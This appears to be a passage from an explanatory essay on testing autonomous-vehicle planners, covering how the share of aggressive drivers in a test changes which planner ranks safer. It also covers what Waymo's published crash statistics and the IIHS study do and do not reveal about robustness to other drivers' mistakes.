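The mixture of drivers can also decide which planner wins. Suppose planner A crashes in 4% of encounters with aggressive drivers and in 0.1% of encounters with everyone else. For planner B, the rates are 1% and 0.2%. If a share *s* of drivers is aggressive, the overall crash rates are

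A: 4% × *s* + 0.1% × (1 − *s*)

B: 1% × *s* + 0.2% × (1 − *s*).

In a test where half the drivers are aggressive, planner B has a crash rate of 0.6%, compared with 2.05% for planner A. On a road where only 2% of drivers are aggressive, planner A is safer, with a crash rate of 0.18% compared with 0.22% for planner B. Their crash rates are equal when about 3.2% of drivers are aggressive. A test that concentrates on dangerous drivers can therefore favour the planner that would crash more often in ordinary traffic.

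Testing only with a realistic mixture would avoid this problem but take far too long. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.18% and 0.22%, a tester would need more than 200,000 encounters per planner. Testing planners against each kind of driver separately is more efficient. About 420 encounters per planner are enough to detect the difference with aggressive drivers, and about 23,500 with the others. The tester can then calculate the overall rate for any city whose mixture is known. If the mixture is uncertain, the tester can at least use the separate rates to see how much the ranking depends on it.

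### Crash records of driverless fleets

Driverless cars on public roads meet each kind of driver as often as it occurs in real traffic. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

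Waymo's more recent figures cover over five times that distance, in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmarks. An earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles is closer to the crossing game because it covers crashes at intersections. It found 96% fewer of them, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

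These records are good evidence that the cars cope with the ordinary range of human behaviour. People who misjudge a gap, look at a phone or run a red light are a normal part of city traffic, and a planner that regularly failed to handle them would probably not have such low rates.

However, a self-driving car can have a lower crash rate than human drivers without being more robust to other people's mistakes. The human benchmark includes crashes that drivers caused because they were drunk, tired or distracted. A car that never caused such crashes would crash less often even if it handled other people's mistakes no better than an average driver.

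Teoh and colleagues' results for different types of crash help to separate these effects. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The larger reduction is in the crashes that the car can most easily prevent. The 40% reduction is still encouraging, since a planner that often braked without an obvious reason might have been rear-ended more often than a human driver. But the rate at which a car is rear-ended reflects how predictable it is to the driver behind, and hardly tests how well it forecasts a driver who might cut across its path.

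The totals also combine places and software versions. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) notes that the institute's data ended in 2024 and that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. Crash records do not include the time that cars lose by waiting, so they cannot show whether a fleet is safer partly because it is overcautious. They do not isolate the planner's effect either, because a low crash rate may also come from better sensors, faster reactions or the choice of routes.

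Rare kinds of odd behaviour are the hardest to assess, because the records cover only crashes, not every encounter with the behaviour. If a particular manoeuvre happens once in a million miles and the car crashes in 5% of these encounters, it adds 0.05 crashes per million miles, about 4% of the total rate of 1.28. If a software update doubled the risk to 10%, the total would rise only to 1.33.

The same change would mean about 27 such crashes instead of 14 over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. An analyst could notice the increase only if the reports described what the other driver did. To calculate the risk per encounter, the analyst would also need the company to count encounters that didn't end in a crash. Teoh and colleagues had to classify the written crash reports by hand, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.
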